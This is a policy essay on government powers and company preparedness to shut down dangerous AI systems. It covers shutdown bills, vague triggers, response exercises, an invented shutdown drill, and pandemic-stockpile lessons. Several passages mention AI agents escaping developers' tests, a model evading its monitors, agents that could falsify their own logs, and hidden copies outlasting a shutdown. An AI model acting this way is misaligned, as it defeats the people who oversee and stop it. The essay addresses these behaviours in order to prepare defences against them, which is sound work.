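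A British shutdown power might not reach a superintelligence built abroad, even if a minister turned off every data centre in London. But it would have more modest uses. If an agent were running on rented machines in Britain, a local order would stop it, or at least shut down one of the places it was running, whoever had built it. And if British essential services were connected to a foreign model that had begun to misbehave, disconnecting them would limit the damage at home. The government evidently accepts this second point, since its proposal on suppliers depends on it.

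The objection is also much weaker in the United States, where several leading developers are based. The June order cut off customers worldwide. Companies can also withhold a model from a single country. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. A British or European order would therefore probably remove a model only from that market, while an American order to stop inference could shut the model down for everyone, unless copies existed elsewhere.

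Smith uses the same figures to warn that regulation already makes companies slower to offer their best models in Britain, which needs them for cyber defence. The warning applies more to routine inspection and testing, which every release might have to go through, than to an emergency power that ministers might never use. But companies might still hesitate to offer their models in Britain if they thought ministers would use the power carelessly.

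Some people who call for national powers see them as parts of an international system. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, from ControlAI, which campaigns for such controls, argues that a regulator may need to stop several companies at once and that governments could also build an international switch. An agreement to build one would answer the futility objection, but each member would still need the legal power to carry out its share. If Britain signed without a domestic law in place, Parliament would have to pass one before ministers could act. The government has at least accepted the need for agreement. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) quoted Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

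A critic quoted in ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem* accepts the objection but argues that Britain should worry more about foreign governments and companies that can switch off services it depends on. In a survey by Proton, a software company that sells alternatives to American services, 74% of respondents worried about losing access in this way. The June order showed that the worry was reasonable, and the chair of the Commons technology committee cited the order in the debate four days later. Reducing that dependence would make a British shutdown easier to bear, but it would not give Britain a way to stop a dangerous system.

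### Vague triggers and abuse

An official with the power to shut down dangerous AI systems could also shut down a harmless one, for political reasons or by mistake. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that the shutdown proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

The House bill specifies who decides and what the order can cover, but it only loosely defines when an order can be issued. A loss-of-control scenario includes any case in which a system behaves "contrary to the instruction" of its developer or operator in a "high-stakes context", which the bill does not define. A bank's AI agent that ignored an instruction and sent a payment to the wrong account might qualify. The response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a whole model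 over one payment, but the Secretary would judge that first and a court would review the decision only later. A hostile Secretary could search a company's ordinary failures for one that fitted the definition.

American officials have already given companies reason to worry. Besides the June order, the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law previously reserved for foreign adversaries. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. The court's willingness to intervene is somewhat reassuring, but a shutdown could do far more damage than a lost contract before a judge could review the order.

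Supporters can answer that officials are already using broad powers without clear rules, as Small Wars Journal noted about the June order. A law with written triggers, a report to Congress and a right of appeal would improve on a private letter. The reason given for the June order was that users had bypassed a model's safeguards, which might not have counted as a covered incident under the House bill.

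That answer works only if the new law replaces the old powers. But the House bill leaves export controls untouched, so an administration that could not meet the new test could send another letter under the old law. Congress could prevent this by making the new procedure the only lawful way to stop a domestic AI system in an emergency, though presidents would probably resist losing the alternative. Congress could also require a second official or a judge to confirm an order within a few days. Confirming the order afterward would not slow the shutdown, and officials would have more reason to collect evidence if they knew someone else would soon examine it.

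The non-public information that companies submit under the bill is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, which makes outside checks harder. Some of this information would be dangerous to publish, such as how a model evaded its monitors. But if only Congress, the company and the courts saw the evidence, the public might never learn whether the danger had been real, as happened in June.

### The "internet kill switch" of 2010

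Americans had a similar argument in June 2010, when Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. The bill would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and order the owners of critical infrastructure to take protective measures. Opponents called it an "internet kill switch", and it became known by that name.

The sponsors replied that the president already had a much cruder power. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president who proclaims a state or threat of war close "any facility or station for wire communication". Congress extended the section to telephone and telegraph networks weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It does not mention the internet, which came later, but lawyers have argued that it could apply. Under the narrower new bill, emergency measures would have expired after 30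 days unless renewed, and a committee added a requirement for Congress to approve any emergency longer than 120 days.

In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off most of the country's internet access during mass protests, and the comparison became much more damaging. The next month the senators introduced a new version with a more reassuring name, the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act. It said no official could use it to shut down the internet and gave companies a right to challenge decisions in court. Congress did not pass it either.

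Critics had good reason to fear what a government might do, as the events in Egypt showed. But defeating the bill left the power they feared in force under section 706, without the proposed limits. Similarly, if Congress rejects every AI shutdown bill, officials will still have export controls and might also try section 706. To use section 706, a president would first have to proclaim a state or threat of war, and a court would then have to accept that a data centre is a communications facility. A desperate enough government might act before a court ruled on that question.

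The episode is less useful for judging whether the power would have worked, since nobody ever used it. It does suggest that the name matters, because the public came to see a proposal to let officials order protective measures as a plan to turn off the internet. Lieu and Moran put "kill switch" in the title of their bill, which attracts attention but suggests a single button that stops everything, although most of the bill is about smaller measures.

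### Drafting in calm and in crisis

People who want a law now often argue that legislators draft better before an emergency than during one, and two recent emergency laws give them some support. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Americans spent years arguing about surveillance powers that few members had time to study. Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020. When prosecutors first reviewed the charges brought under it, they found that all 44 were wrong because there was no evidence that the people charged were potentially infectious.

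But even a carefully limited law written before an emergency may do little to restrain ministers who can use a less limited one. When the pandemic began, Britain already had the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make almost any kind of emergency regulation if the need is urgent and existing laws are inadequate. These regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case unless ministers make new ones. The government chose instead to rely on other laws with looser controls.

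Another weakness of early drafting is that drafters have to guess what the emergency will look like. The shutdown proposals of 2026 concentrated on commercial models and did not clearly provide for an escape from a company's own tests. More time does not always produce cleaner text either. When the peers added prison sentences to Sobel's clause, they renumbered the later subsections but did not update the references between them. The part that guarantees an operator notice and a route to the High Court now refers to the list of punishments instead of the minister's powers. Someone will probably correct this if the clause advances, but a company's lawyers could exploit the error in an emergency.

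Legislators who act early can test a draft law against past incidents, ask officials to rehearse using it, and then amend it. In a crisis they will know more about the danger but have little time to test anything, and their colleagues may be afraid to object. This favours writing the basic law early, especially the parts that do not depend on predicting the emergency, such as who can order a shutdown, how to verify the order and how to appeal it. The definition of an incident is harder to get right and will need revising more often.

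Passing a law early also shortens the lead time, even if the text needs changes later, because companies will not install equipment for a law that does not yet exist. TechRound argues that a legal switch provides no control without technical infrastructure.

### Powers that expire

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Neither the House bill nor Sobel's clause has one. A sunset clause would suit a shutdown power because AI changes quickly and because people who fear abuse might accept a temporary law more readily than a permanent one.

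Expiry clauses have a mixed record. They force legislators to decide whether to keep a power, but don't ensure that they decide carefully. Congress gave many of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers an expiry date at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006. One of the remaining temporary provisions was the legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended that practice in 2015, when the provision was about to expire and Edward Snowden's leaks had made the practice controversial. Without the deadline, supporters of the old system could have refused to hold a vote. In Britain, most of the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers did end within two years, but by then the emergency had largely passed.

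If the whole shutdown law expired after three years, companies might stop maintaining their controls in the last year, and a deadlocked Congress could fail to renew the law just as the danger was growing. Congress could avoid this by making the duty to maintain and practise the controls permanent, while requiring a vote every few years to renew the government's power to order shutdowns. Companies would still be able to stop their own systems if that power lapsed.

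Individual orders need an expiry date as well. Neither the American bill nor the British clause limits how long a shutdown can last, so a mistaken order could stay in place until the minister or a court agreed to lift it. If orders lapsed after 14 days, officials would have to show again that the danger remained in order to extend a shutdown. In June, that deadline would have fallen on the 26th, the day the Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5's ordinary customers would have received either an explanation or renewed access to their model that day.

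## Response plans and exercises for AI emergencies

An official with clear authority to order a shutdown still needs a plan and people who have practised it. Most published plans follow the same order: detect the problem, confirm it, contain it, remove the cause and recover. They are weakest at the start. Somani and colleagues reviewed the field in July 2025 and found no agreement on which AI abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best. Developers relied on their own tests and monitoring to detect problems, with little outside checking, and their safety policies handled escalation differently. The same behaviour could therefore lead one company to call the government and another to file a routine bug report.

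### Sorting incidents by the size of the shutdown

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts incidents by how much people would have to shut down. In Class 0, they isolate particular systems or rely on automatic kill switches. In Class 1, they shut down networks or computing infrastructure, perhaps across a whole country. In Class 2, governments cut off electricity and industrial production, and accept catastrophic damage because the alternative might be extinction.

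The plan also depends on whether the loss of control is an accident. If many AI agents are competing for resources faster than people can supervise them, disconnecting them from each other should end the problem. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading, because operators can reset them quickly. An AI that deliberately resists control will adapt to whatever people do. Officials would need to escalate step by step and keep the restrictions in place until they had removed the threat, since the AI might have left dormant copies on other devices.

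Responders may not know which kind of incident they face. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework, and in July Hugging Face disclosed its break-in without knowing who or what was behind it. Responders could treat every unexplained incident as deliberate until somebody shows otherwise. That does little harm when the response is to pause one agent, but a great deal when it is to disconnect a country's networks.

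Circuit breakers are also easier to prepare. Gruetzemacher argues that companies and regulators could install them now with fairly little political difficulty, while the escalating measures need national-security-level authorisation.

### China's emergency rules

China has added AI to its general system for handling disasters. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang and colleagues report. Chinese law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases: prevention, monitoring, rescue and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI services.

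The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Companies should prepare in advance, automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly in an emergency and review their performance afterwards. A common severity scale would help with the problem Somani and colleagues found, because a company and a ministry could agree on how serious an incident was without first having to define their terms.

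But Zhang and colleagues judge that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes, and that much of the technical work remains to be done. Guidelines written for AI services might also be poorly suited to a model escaping from a company's internal tests.

### What became of the American proposals of 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) makes ten recommendations to the US government, drawing on fields such as counter-terrorism and pandemic preparedness. In one of its scenarios, employees of an AI company believe that its new system threatens national security but do not know whom to tell. The paper therefore recommends a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. It also recommends regular interviews with developers' employees, inspectors stationed inside companies (as at nuclear plants), an emergency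 preparedness unit, response plans with fixed triggers, and regular drills.

The government has adopted little of this in full. The White House's AI Action Plan called for federal incident-response frameworks, but according to The Future Society there is still no federal plan for a system that crosses a dangerous threshold. Under the June 2026 order, developers can volunteer to share models with officials before release, but the order does not place inspectors at developers' sites. The proposal to divide responsibilities clearly between agencies is in the House bill, which Congress has not passed. Officials have taken part in exercises, though mostly as guests of research organisations, and the hotline still seems to be only a proposal.

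### Britain's planned response capability

Narayan promised Parliament a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, saying the government must be able to find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain the risks and support the people affected. His statement did not give the team's size, budget, legal powers or start date. He said only that the government was developing its plans with the National Cyber Security Centre, the culture department and the AI Security Institute.

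The new team's most important limitation is its lack of legal powers. To contain an agent, it would need either a law that let it give orders or a company that agreed to help, and the government had just turned down one such law. Unless ministers change their minds, the team will probably advise and coordinate while companies stop the agents.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says an incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle, which is a good reason to hurry. Officials are further ahead with defence, where two pilot programmes had already used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in software belonging to 18 departments. The AI Security Institute also has more than 100 technical specialists, some of whom could presumably advise during an emergency, but a response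 team needs people on call at night.

### Exercises with officials

The most detailed public record of an AI emergency exercise is RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). It describes four runs of a two-hour tabletop exercise called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. The third group had one official among 12 people, while all 11 people in the fourth were officials. Participants played the senior members of the National Security Council and had to advise the president.

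The exercise opened with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

Every group struggled to work out who had attacked. If it was China, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks, and they could not easily do both. They also doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines on a large scale. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, so they turned to the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors because they had nothing better. One group pointed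 out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed to coordinate a response.

Participants identified some steps worth taking whoever the attacker was, including isolating data centres that might be compromised. This supports preparing for a shutdown, because it suggests that officials would want the capability even before they knew the cause, though they would still have to know which data centres to isolate.

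After the exercise, Smith and colleagues proposed running the scenario again with new options, such as a fast way to attribute the attack or a ready-made playbook for participants to criticise. They did not report any change in government policy.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND developed with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so restraining FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

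The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one instead of responding. They could not assess FlowGPT independently and had to rely on its developer's account. Acting against that developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. International negotiations moved too slowly to help.

The participants wanted thresholds agreed in advance, independent experts and a regular flow of information from developers. Britain's October plans touch on the last two, and the institute that helped design the exercises is working on them. But Narayan's statement did not mention the exercises, and the July escapes are at least as likely to have prompted the plans.

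Other exercises are less well documented. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a war game about a crisis over Taiwan in which American representatives practised responding to China's use of AI, not to an AI that had escaped its developer. The exercise in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* came closer to a shutdown decision. It began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier laboratory, then added signs of foreign interference. The Future Society says it works with federal officials, congressional staff and state agencies to test existing AI laws against imagined crises, but it describes this work only in general terms.

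### What AI companies have promised

OpenAI committed to drills in 2023, when its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* made the company's Preparedness team responsible for managing "safety drills". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 has a section on critical safety incidents that covers detection, triage, response and external reporting. After the July escapes, the company began preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The new version would be a good place to specify how often staff must practise stopping a model and how quickly they must do it.

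Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in May 2025 to develop internal safety procedures for incident scenarios. The July 2026 version provides for a senior officer responsible for the policy, anonymous reporting by staff, and an outside review about once a year of whether the company followed its own procedures. The reviewers could conclude that Anthropic had kept every promise without learning how long it takes to stop a model.

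Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment. The planning Curi describes is mainly about educating members of Congress, who might respond to a disaster by trying to shut AI down. This planning may be sensible, but it doesn't give anyone practice in carrying out shutdown steps such as revoking an agent's credentials.

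No developer appears to have published the result of a timed shutdown drill. Anthropic's test of its monitors against 40 simulated attacks comes closest, but it measured whether the company would notice an attack, not how long staff would take to stop one. In the June withdrawal, Anthropic disabled two models within seven hours of receiving the government's letter. This gives a rough idea of how long it takes to cut off customers' access to a model, but is little help in estimating how long it would take to stop an agent that is hiding.

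### A shutdown drill, step by step

Suppose a developer holds an unannounced drill at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. The organisers have put a harmless test agent inside a sealed copy of part of the company's systems. They have also hidden a second copy of the agent on another machine, with a password that is not on the company's list. The times below are invented.

| Clock | Event | What the organisers time |
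|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The agent uses a password it should not have | The start of the incident |
| 2:09 | Monitoring raises an alert | Detection: 9 minutes |
| 2:21 | The engineer on call opens the alert | Response: 12 minutes |
| 2:39 | The engineer cannot explain the alert and pauses the agent | Decision: 18 minutes |
| 2:44 | Staff revoke the listed credentials, turn off the agent's machine and report that it has stopped | Containment: 5 minutes |
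| 3:30 | A second team finds the hidden copy still running | Finding the error: 46 minutes |
| 3:41 | Staff stop the copy and revoke its password | Actual stop: 101 minutes after the start |
| 5:41 | The second team has seen no further activity for two hours | Verified stop: another 2 hours |
| Monday, 4 pm | Staff restart the repaired system with restrictions | Safe restart: about 38 hours after the start |

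The engineer paused the agent exactly 30 minutes after the alert, just within the limit that OpenAI now sets. But nobody opened the alert for the first 12 minutes. The company could probably save more time by improving how it wakes people up than by building a faster switch.

The staff believed they had finished at 2:44. If the company timed only its own commands, it would report a shutdown in 44 minutes, less than half the time it actually took. The second team found the mistake by checking network traffic and which machines were drawing power, rather than relying on the agent's own logs, which a deceptive agent could falsify. Ideally, the team's members would have had no part in ordering the stop, because people who have just reported success have a reason to overlook evidence against it.

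Staff should also practise reporting incidents to the authorities. California gives a developer 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. Under the EU's code of practice, companies have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. In the drill, staff would write the reports without sending them, and the organisers would time how long it took to gather the facts and get a manager's approval. They could also call the government's emergency contact, explaining that it was a drill, to see whether anyone answered.

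Before the restart, staff have to find out how the agent got the password and close that route. Someone other than the project's manager should approve the restart, because the manager will want the work to resume. The organisers then put the same test agent into the repaired system to see whether it can escape again. OpenAI had no such check in July, when it rebuilt a damaged system and its agents were back on the internet the same day. If the agent can't escape, staff first run the system without a network connection, then restore the connection in stages while they watch the system.

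A company would learn more by varying the drill. It could make the engineer's manager unreachable or disable the usual messaging system. Some alerts should be false alarms, so that staff also practise deciding not to shut down a model that thousands of customers are using. The company would also occasionally need to withdraw a real model from a few customers who agree to it, to find out what they lose, because the sealed copy has no customers.

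### What exercises cannot show

In a tabletop exercise, participants describe actions such as shutting down a data centre but don't carry them out. The discussion may reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but it can't show how long the call would take or whether the machines would stop. Only a drill can test these things, and even a drill is limited because it uses an agent that its organisers understand and can turn off.

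The choice of scenario shapes an exercise's findings. The Robot Insurgency participants, whose scenario was full of hijacked robots and vehicles, wanted ways to shut down connected machines. Another exercise from the same series, described in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), used a biological scenario called "Viral Uplift", and the capabilities proposed included better disease surveillance and early warning. Neither result is evidence of which emergency is more likely. RAND's participants learned after a week that AI agents were responsible, whereas real officials might wait much longer or never be sure.

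Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, argues that the news media treat imagined disasters as evidence of a real threat, and that the American debate about cybersecurity has followed this pattern for 30 years. On this view, the public can't infer from AI executives' rehearsals whether a catastrophe is coming. That is a fair criticism of using exercises to judge how likely a catastrophe is, but it applies less to a finding such as the missing list of infrastructure to unplug, which officials can check whether or not they expect a catastrophe.

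An exercise with willing participants goes more smoothly than an emergency would. RAND chose people for their knowledge of AI or national security, and everyone in the Robot Insurgency exercise played a member of the US government. Nobody played a chief executive who refused an order, or a company lawyer who advised waiting for a court. The participants also did not have to work within a budget when they asked for secure communications, backup systems for food and finance, and a fast shutdown of vulnerable machines. Their requests show what officials would like to have in a crisis, but not whether each item is worth its cost.

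Nobody has to act on the findings of an exercise, and governments have ignored clear warnings from exercises before, notably about pandemics. Sobel's clause would make data-centre operators hold regular exercises, but an operator could hold one every year and fail in the same way each time. Organisers could make that less likely by naming a person to fix each problem, setting a deadline, and repeating the same scenario afterwards. An outside inspector could then compare the times from the two exercises.

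## The record of pandemic stockpiles

Governments have long stockpiled medical supplies for pandemics. These stockpiles resemble a shutdown capability because governments pay for them in advance and hope never to need them. Covid-19 tested several of these programmes in early 2020, and auditors and a public inquiry have since examined their condition at the time. Most had suffered decay, the gradual loss of readiness as stock expires, staff leave, budgets shrink or the threat changes.

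### The American respirators

The US Strategic National Stockpile began in 1998 as a store of drugs and vaccines for chemical and biological attacks. Over the next two decades its managers also had to prepare for influenza, hurricanes and Ebola. Their budget rose sharply after the attacks of 2001 but then stayed roughly flat. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, reports that they first set aside money for staff, security and other fixed costs, then used the rest to replace expiring goods and buy new ones. A separate agency, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), paid for the first batch of many new drugs, but the stockpile had to pay for later batches, so each new drug BARDA developed left it with less money for everything else.

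During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the national stockpile handed out 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that block most airborne particles, and it was not substantially replenished afterward. Congress had paid for the respirators with emergency money, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*, and once that money was gone, replacements had to come out of the ordinary budget. A federally backed task force and a trade association recommended replacing about 100 million masks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked*. The advice was sound, although the trade association's members stood to profit from it.

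The stockpile's managers had about $600 million a year, according to The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020), and gave priority to lifesaving drugs and equipment over respirators. Hospitals could buy respirators from ordinary suppliers, whereas nobody else was storing treatments for anthrax or nerve gas. This made sense for an emergency in one city, but in a pandemic every hospital needed respirators at the same time, and most kept only enough for normal use.

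When Covid-19 arrived, the stockpile held about 13 million N95 respirators, 15% of the number it had handed out in 2009. The health department placed its first bulk order on 12 March 2020, and Fortune (2020) reported that large deliveries would not begin until the end of April.

The stockpile's staff did their part well, adapting a plan written for influenza and shipping 90% of the pandemic supplies to the states between 11 and 24 March. Their superiors had been less careful. The committee that advised on what to buy did not meet from 2018 to 2020, so managers were still relying on a review of the 2016 inventory. In October 2018 the health department moved the stockpile from one of its agencies to another. Employees told auditors they had never seen a plan for the move, and two years later staff were still switching between the two agencies' computer systems.

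### A cheap ventilator that never arrived

The stockpile also needed ventilators. Officials wanted up to 40,000 portable ones for less than $3,000 each, according to a New York Times investigation reposted as *Project Aura*. *The Missing Ventilator Stockpile Was Not Inevitable*, by the law firm Constantine Cannon, puts that at under a third of the normal price.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2007 | Officials ask a panel of experts what the ventilator should do |
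| 2010 | BARDA gives Newport Medical Instruments, a small Californian firm, a three-year contract for $6.7 million |
| 2012 | Covidien, a much larger manufacturer, buys Newport |
| 2014 | Covidien asks to leave the contract, and BARDA hires Philips for $13.8 million |
| January 2020 | Philips offers to speed up delivery, and officials take about six weeks to reply |
| April 2020 | The government negotiates a new contract with Philips at a much higher price |

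Newport had designed a prototype that met the price limit. After the takeover, Covidien asked for more money and a higher selling price, and it got an extra $1.4 million. It reassigned many of the project's staff and later complained that the contract was not profitable enough, according to a summary of the Times investigation in Daily Kos' *Today in The NY Times a story that shows good government intentions*. Some officials and rival executives suspected that Covidien had bought Newport to keep a cheap competitor off the market. Nobody has proved this, and the project could have failed without any such plan, because a large company had little reason to put its best engineers on a low-priced machine for a customer that might order only once.

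According to the contract notice in SAM Daily (2014), Philips had until 2017 to develop its ventilator, but it had delivered none to the stockpile when the pandemic began. DOTmed reports that the government then ordered almost 43,000 from the company for $646.7 million, or about $15,000 each. According to TribLive, congressional investigators concluded that this was nearly five times the 2014 price for essentially the same model. The government later cancelled most of the order.

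BARDA could have paid two firms to develop the ventilator, or bought the right to give Newport's design to another manufacturer. Governments that buy shutdown technology should consider the same precautions. If an AI developer buys the only start-up that makes independent monitoring software, the developer may have little interest in selling a product that helps officials shut down its own models.

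### What California saved

In 2006 California's governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, proposed buying two mobile hospitals, 7,183 ventilators and 3.7 million courses of antiviral drugs, according to the California Department of Finance (2006). The state ended up with three hospitals of 200 beds each, 2,400 ventilators and 50 million N95 respirators. Symon (2020) puts the programme's total cost at $200 million. The hospitals accounted for $18.3 million of this, and keeping them ready cost another $1.7 million a year, according to California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*.

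In 2011 California had a large deficit, and legislators from both parties agreed to stop paying for the upkeep of its mobile hospitals. *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, warned that without maintenance the hospitals would be useless in a disaster, because staff would need too long to test the equipment and replace old medicines. In 2013 the Idyllwild Town Crier reported that the programme relied on piecemeal funding and that officials had removed the only mobile hospital in Southern California to save money.

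By March 2020 the mobile hospitals had become large tents without medical equipment. RedState's *CA Dismantled Its Mobile Hospital System, Ventilator, Respirator Stockpiles in 2011* (2020), a partisan article drawing on Los Angeles Times reporting, adds that California had given its ventilators to counties and hospitals, some of which apparently resold them. The state still had 21 million respirators, all out of date.

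Cutting the upkeep saved about $15 million over nine years. Comparing that with the $36 million needed to replace the ventilators alone, at the price the federal government agreed in April 2020, makes the cut look worse than it was, because the $1.7 million a year paid only for the hospitals. If a respirator cost 50 cents and lasted five years, replacing 50 million of them on schedule would have cost another $5 million a year, bringing the total upkeep to roughly $60 million over the nine years. Fifty million usable respirators would probably have been worth far more than that in March 2020, when some hospitals were telling staff to make one last for days. It is harder to say this of the mobile hospitals, since many of the field hospitals that American cities set up that spring treated few patients.

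California's experience also complicates the case for building early. The state bought its equipment 14 years before Covid-19 and stopped maintaining it five years later. A shutdown capability could be neglected in the same way, and might then offer protection only for its first few years, unless its upkeep were much harder to cut.

### Britain's expired masks and missing gowns

Britain built up its stockpile after the 2009 pandemic, planning for a 15-week wave of influenza. Officials intended the supplies only for hospitals to use in treating patients with symptoms. In January 2020 the stockpile held 400 million items of protective equipment. Even with a smaller reserve bought in case Britain left the European Union without a deal, there was enough of most types to last two weeks or less, according to the National Audit Office's *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the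 COVID-19 pandemic* (2020).

Much of the UK's stockpile was too old to use. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 Report* on medical supplies (Hallett, 2026), England had 3.8 million high-grade masks in January 2020, but officials expected only 34% to be usable by April. Wales had none in date. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) says that some of Scotland's masks had expired more than ten years earlier. Laboratories can test old masks and extend their use, but in 2020 they had to rush this, and nobody had time to explain the testing properly to the nurses and doctors who received masks with old dates on them.

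The stockpile had no gowns because decisions were slow. In June 2019, expert advisers recommended buying 20 million. The board responsible discussed this in October and started the purchase in February 2020. The National Audit Office found that on 21 April, central stocks held 3% of the gowns needed for a single day. Hallett blames a structure with too many layers, in which several bodies had to agree but did not meet often enough. Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior official, told the inquiry that this pace was not unusual.

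Officials had also arranged for suppliers to deliver more equipment at short notice. They checked every six months that each supplier could do so, and activated the contracts on 31 January 2020. The suppliers failed to deliver because countries around the world were ordering the same goods, largely from China. Checking suppliers one at a time could not have revealed this problem. Similarly, a government that planned to shut down a model by calling a few cloud engineers could find them unavailable if every other government was calling them too.

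Britain then bought protective equipment at any price, spending about £14.9 billion, of which Hallett considers almost £10 billion wasted. The head of the National Audit Office estimated that higher prices alone had cost taxpayers around £10 billion, according to BBC News' *Covid*. The two figures overlap. Officials also bought too much, and at one point were paying £7 million a month to store 3.9 billion surplus items, according to Civil Service World's *DHSC may not achieve value for money on 176 PPE contracts*. A better stockpile would have let officials buy less during the weeks when prices were rising fastest, though it would not have lasted the whole pandemic.

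### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people from across British government spent three days rehearsing for an influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population. They concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", and ministers received that warning. The inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), describes what happened next.

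A committee of ministers discussed the exercise in February 2017, without mentioning its main conclusion, and never met again. It set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the work, but the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019 because officials were busy preparing for a no-deal Brexit. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. By June 2020, the government had still not finished acting on 14 of the 22 lessons from the exercise.

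Few people outside the government could press for action. Only eight of 42 local emergency partnerships took part in the exercise, and the association representing local councils did not obtain the report until 2020, after another organisation had gone to court.

Finishing the work would have helped, but less than the list of lessons suggests. The exercise's scenario started in the seventh week of the pandemic, too late for participants to practise stopping the disease from spreading. Nobody tested whether suppliers could keep delivering protective equipment, and participants judged the arrangements for buying ventilators "robust", which proved wrong during Covid-19. More broadly, Hallett criticises Britain for having "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its planners had concentrated on influenza and made no plans to test millions of people for a virus that many carried without symptoms.

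Some of the preparation proved useful. The readiness board had finished a draft emergency law, which helped Parliament pass the Coronavirus Act quickly, although the Act had faults. Unlike masks, a draft law needs no storage space and can be revised when circumstances change. Ministers also argued that preparing for a no-deal Brexit had given them about 15,000 extra staff and a better understanding of supply chains.

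### Crimson Contagion

The United States ran a similar rehearsal, called Crimson Contagion, in August 2019. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, a new strain of bird flu infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000, according to a New York Times article republished by Pulse Uganda.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) predicted much of what went wrong in spring 2020. The health department would lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. It did not have the more than $10 billion it would need immediately. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and foreign factories could not meet the world's demand. State officials did not know how to ask for supplies.

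The department issued the report in January 2020, the month of the first American Covid-19 cases, and the inspector general accepts that agencies had no time to act on it. But officials had already heard the warning about factories after the 2009 pandemic and again after the 2014 Ebola outbreak, and nobody had both the job and the money to fix the problem.

On 19 March 2020 the White House transferred leadership of the response from the health department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and the states' established channels for requesting supplies broke down.

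### Why the smallpox vaccine lasted

The United States has kept a stock of smallpox vaccine since the attacks of 2001, even though the disease had been eradicated by 1980. The stock survived the same tight budgets that left the country short of respirators. The last purchasing plan before Covid-19 included smallpox contracts, but the inspector general found no specific contracts for protective equipment.

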